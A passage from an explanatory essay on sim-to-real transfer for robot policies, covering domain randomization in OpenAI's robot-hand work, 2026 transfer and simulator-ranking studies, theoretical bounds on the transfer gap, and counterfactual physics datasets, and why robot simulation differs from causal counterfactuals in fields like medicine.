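Policies with memory also did better on the real hand, managing a median of 13 rotations compared with 3.5 for those without. After five seconds with a simulated block, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from the policy's memory 80% of the time. The policy was inferring a hidden property of its world from what had happened so far, much as abduction does, though nobody had trained it to report the block's size.

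A year later, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world. The program repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly.

The table shows the median number of block rotations for several policies, with ten trials on the robot for each.

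| Policy | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 50 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again for the 2019 study | 50 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | 50 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 50 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 50 | 42 |

All five policies have the same median score in simulation, but on the robot one barely works and another nearly reaches the maximum. Average scores in simulation don't predict performance on the robot any better. The policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation, compared with 40.5 for the policy trained with automatic ranges for the same amount of time. On the robot, it averaged 2.7 compared with 13.3. The simulated test used the same hand-set ranges, so the first policy was tested in conditions it had trained on.

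The second row also shows how easily transfer can fail. The policy was identical, but OpenAI had changed both the robot and the simulator since 2018.

The best Rubik's Cube policy completed a sequence of 15 face rotations in 60% of trials and a sequence of 26 in 20%, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the positions of its faces. When the system had to estimate those positions from camera images, the rates fell to 20% and zero. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) later reported in *DeXtreme* that they had successfully transferred a block-turning policy from another simulator to a different, cheaper robot hand.

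### How far the gap has closed

By 2026, training in simulation alone was enough for some useful tasks. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy trained on simulated demonstrations from a collection of 1.7 million, which succeeded in 79.2% of real attempts to pick up and place objects. A leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data succeeded in 39.2%. The amount and variety of simulated data can't fully explain the lead, because another policy with an older design reached 46.5% after training on the same data. The robot did worse at opening doors, managing 2 out of 9, partly because of hardware faults.

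In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm for a task that needs more precision, taking over from a surgeon the retractor that holds a surgical cut open. In 50 attempts on a model abdomen, the robot grasped the retractor 90% of the time, close to its 94% in simulation, and kept the opening as the surgeon had set it 78% of the time.

Their success depended on choices whose importance would not have been clear from simulation alone. The robot's camera images normally show only the instrument, with everything else blacked out. Without this mask, the success rate for grasping fell from 94% to 88% in simulation but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. Blacking out the background serves the same purpose as the random colours Tobin and colleagues used.

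Other results are more modest. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports success in 14 of 40 real attempts across four tasks after training only on simulated demonstrations. In *ARSTAG* (2026), the best policy grasped a brick in 92.5% of attempts and stacked bowls in 75%, but stacking small blocks and inserting screws remained difficult. Small errors in the simulator seem to reduce performance most on tasks that depend on exact alignment and contact.

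A simulator can help researchers choose between policies even if its success rates are wrong. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran four trained policies and a language-model agent on a low-cost robot arm and in a simulated copy of it. None of them had trained on real data from that set-up. The simulator ranked all five correctly but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points.

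*SimFoundry* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which simulation underestimated real success. Three policies stacked dishes in 100%, 100% and 40% of real attempts, but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in 8 of 9 comparisons, but the simulated success rates were off by about 31 percentage points on average.

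Even the ranking of policies in a simulator doesn't always match their ranking on real robots. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two policies for a humanoid robot. The policy trained in simulation scored 39% in the simulator, against 31% for the one trained on real data, but on the real robot it scored 35% against 40%. These differences are small enough that chance could explain the reversal. But Hickok also cites a study in which results from SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for testing robot policies, agreed only weakly with 1,115 new real trials. He cautions that a good match applies only to the simulator, policies and set-up that researchers have checked.

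### When randomization should work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove limits on how much a policy can lose by training only in randomized simulators. They define the gap as the total reward that the best possible policy would earn in the real world minus the reward that the trained policy earns there. If there are M possible simulators and the robot acts for H steps, the gap is at most proportional to

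D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any situation to any other. If H rises from 100 to 10,000, this bound becomes about ten times larger, ignoring the logarithm. The robot takes a hundred times as many steps, so its average loss per step falls to about a tenth. It does better over time because it can learn which kind of world it is in. Doubling the number of simulators makes the bound about 2.8 times larger.

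The proof needs several assumptions:

- One of the simulators matches the real world exactly.
- The robot can recover from any mistake in a reasonable time.
- The policy can remember what has happened so far.
- Training finds the policy with the best average score over the simulators.

Without the second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, the worst possible rate. OpenAI's hand didn't meet the first two assumptions, because the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator lacked, and dropping the block ended the trial. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the hand worked, though it helps explain why memory was so valuable.

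Properties such as friction can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible simulators. For this case, Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that training has some chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, and that the policy's score changes little between similar simulators. The main part of the bound is inversely proportional to that chance. Suppose each property independently has a 20% chance of landing close enough to its real value. All of them would be close in 0.8% of simulated worlds if there were three properties, and in about one in ten million if there were ten.

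*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) concludes from this problem that the designer needs strong prior knowledge of the real world to choose the ranges well. These are worst-case limits, and real tasks can tolerate more error. For example, a policy for turning blocks may work well even with the wrong value for a property that barely affects the block.

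### Replaying a collision

Most robot training is about what will happen if the robot acts, but researchers have also built simulated worlds for physical counterfactuals. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of short artificial videos of colliding objects, with questions about them. Some questions are about whether a collision would have happened if a particular object had been removed, which researchers can answer by rerunning the simulation without that object. Models at the time described the videos well but did poorly on questions that required prediction, explanation or counterfactual reasoning.

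*CoPhy* (2019) is closer to the three steps of abduction, intervention and prediction. A network is shown how a scene begins and what happens next, such as a tower of blocks falling. It is then given a changed starting position and must predict the new outcome. Hidden properties such as mass and friction stay the same in both versions, so the first outcome helps predict the second. A network that does not use the first outcome can only predict what such a tower would usually do.

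*CausalWorld* (2020) provides a simulated robot that manipulates objects, and researchers can change properties of its environment to create new tasks. This tests whether a skill still works after an intervention more than whether the robot can answer a question about a past case. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapted CoPhy's method for agents in CausalWorld.

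None of the three original studies tested the skills learned in these worlds on real scenes. *CausalWorld* mentions transfer to the real robot only as a possibility, and the 2022 study also ran its tests in simulation. Later work still uses the artificial videos. For example, *Asking the World* (2026) includes a test on 1,000 of them.

The absence of a real-world test is more disappointing because one would be feasible. Somebody could film balls colliding on a table, put them back and repeat the shot with one ball removed. The starting positions would never be exactly the same, and small differences can grow with every collision. But for one or two collisions, the second film would be a reasonable check on a counterfactual answer, as rerunning the same database query was. This method wouldn't work for patients or harvests, because nobody can return them to their starting state.

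### What a robot's failures reveal

Training on random causal models is also a form of domain randomization, in which the generator's prior replaces the ranges for friction and mass. The success of robots trained this way is weaker evidence for causal question answering than it might seem, because the robots' designers start with much more knowledge, including well-tested equations of motion and parts they can weigh and measure. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%, in many cases around values they had calibrated on the real system. Automatic randomization used wider ranges, with gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, but kept the same equations.

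There are no comparable equations for how a tax reform affects a country or why a war began. A designer has to guess which variables matter, how they are connected, and what the numerical values are. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, before anyone chooses the equations. Historical and economic knowledge rules out many of these graphs, but much less firmly than physics rules out a dropped block moving upwards.

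Robot designers also learn from failure, so the real world can influence training even when the policy is trained without real data, as in the best-known transfer results. OpenAI's 2018 result followed months of adjusting the randomization ranges and checking them on the robot. For the Rubik's Cube, the team recorded the real hand's joint movements and calibrated the simulated hand to match. Tests on the robot were also needed to show how different the five policies with a median of 50 were.

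This feedback can be automatic. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work that repeatedly adjusts the ranges used to randomize the simulator's parameters until a policy behaves in simulation as it does on the real robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a method that uses existing recordings from the real system to choose the ranges before training.

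A wrong counterfactual gives no such signal. If a model overestimates what an unirrigated field would have yielded with irrigation, nothing reveals the mistake. Researchers could irrigate similar fields next year and use the results to correct the simulator's average yields, but they could not correct how it relates a single field's yield without irrigation to the yield that same field would have had with it.

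Robots don't have this problem, because their success depends only on what their actions do. If two simulators respond in the same way to everything a robot can try, the same policy is best in both. But the two drug worlds give different answers for the untreated patient, even though no trial can tell them apart.
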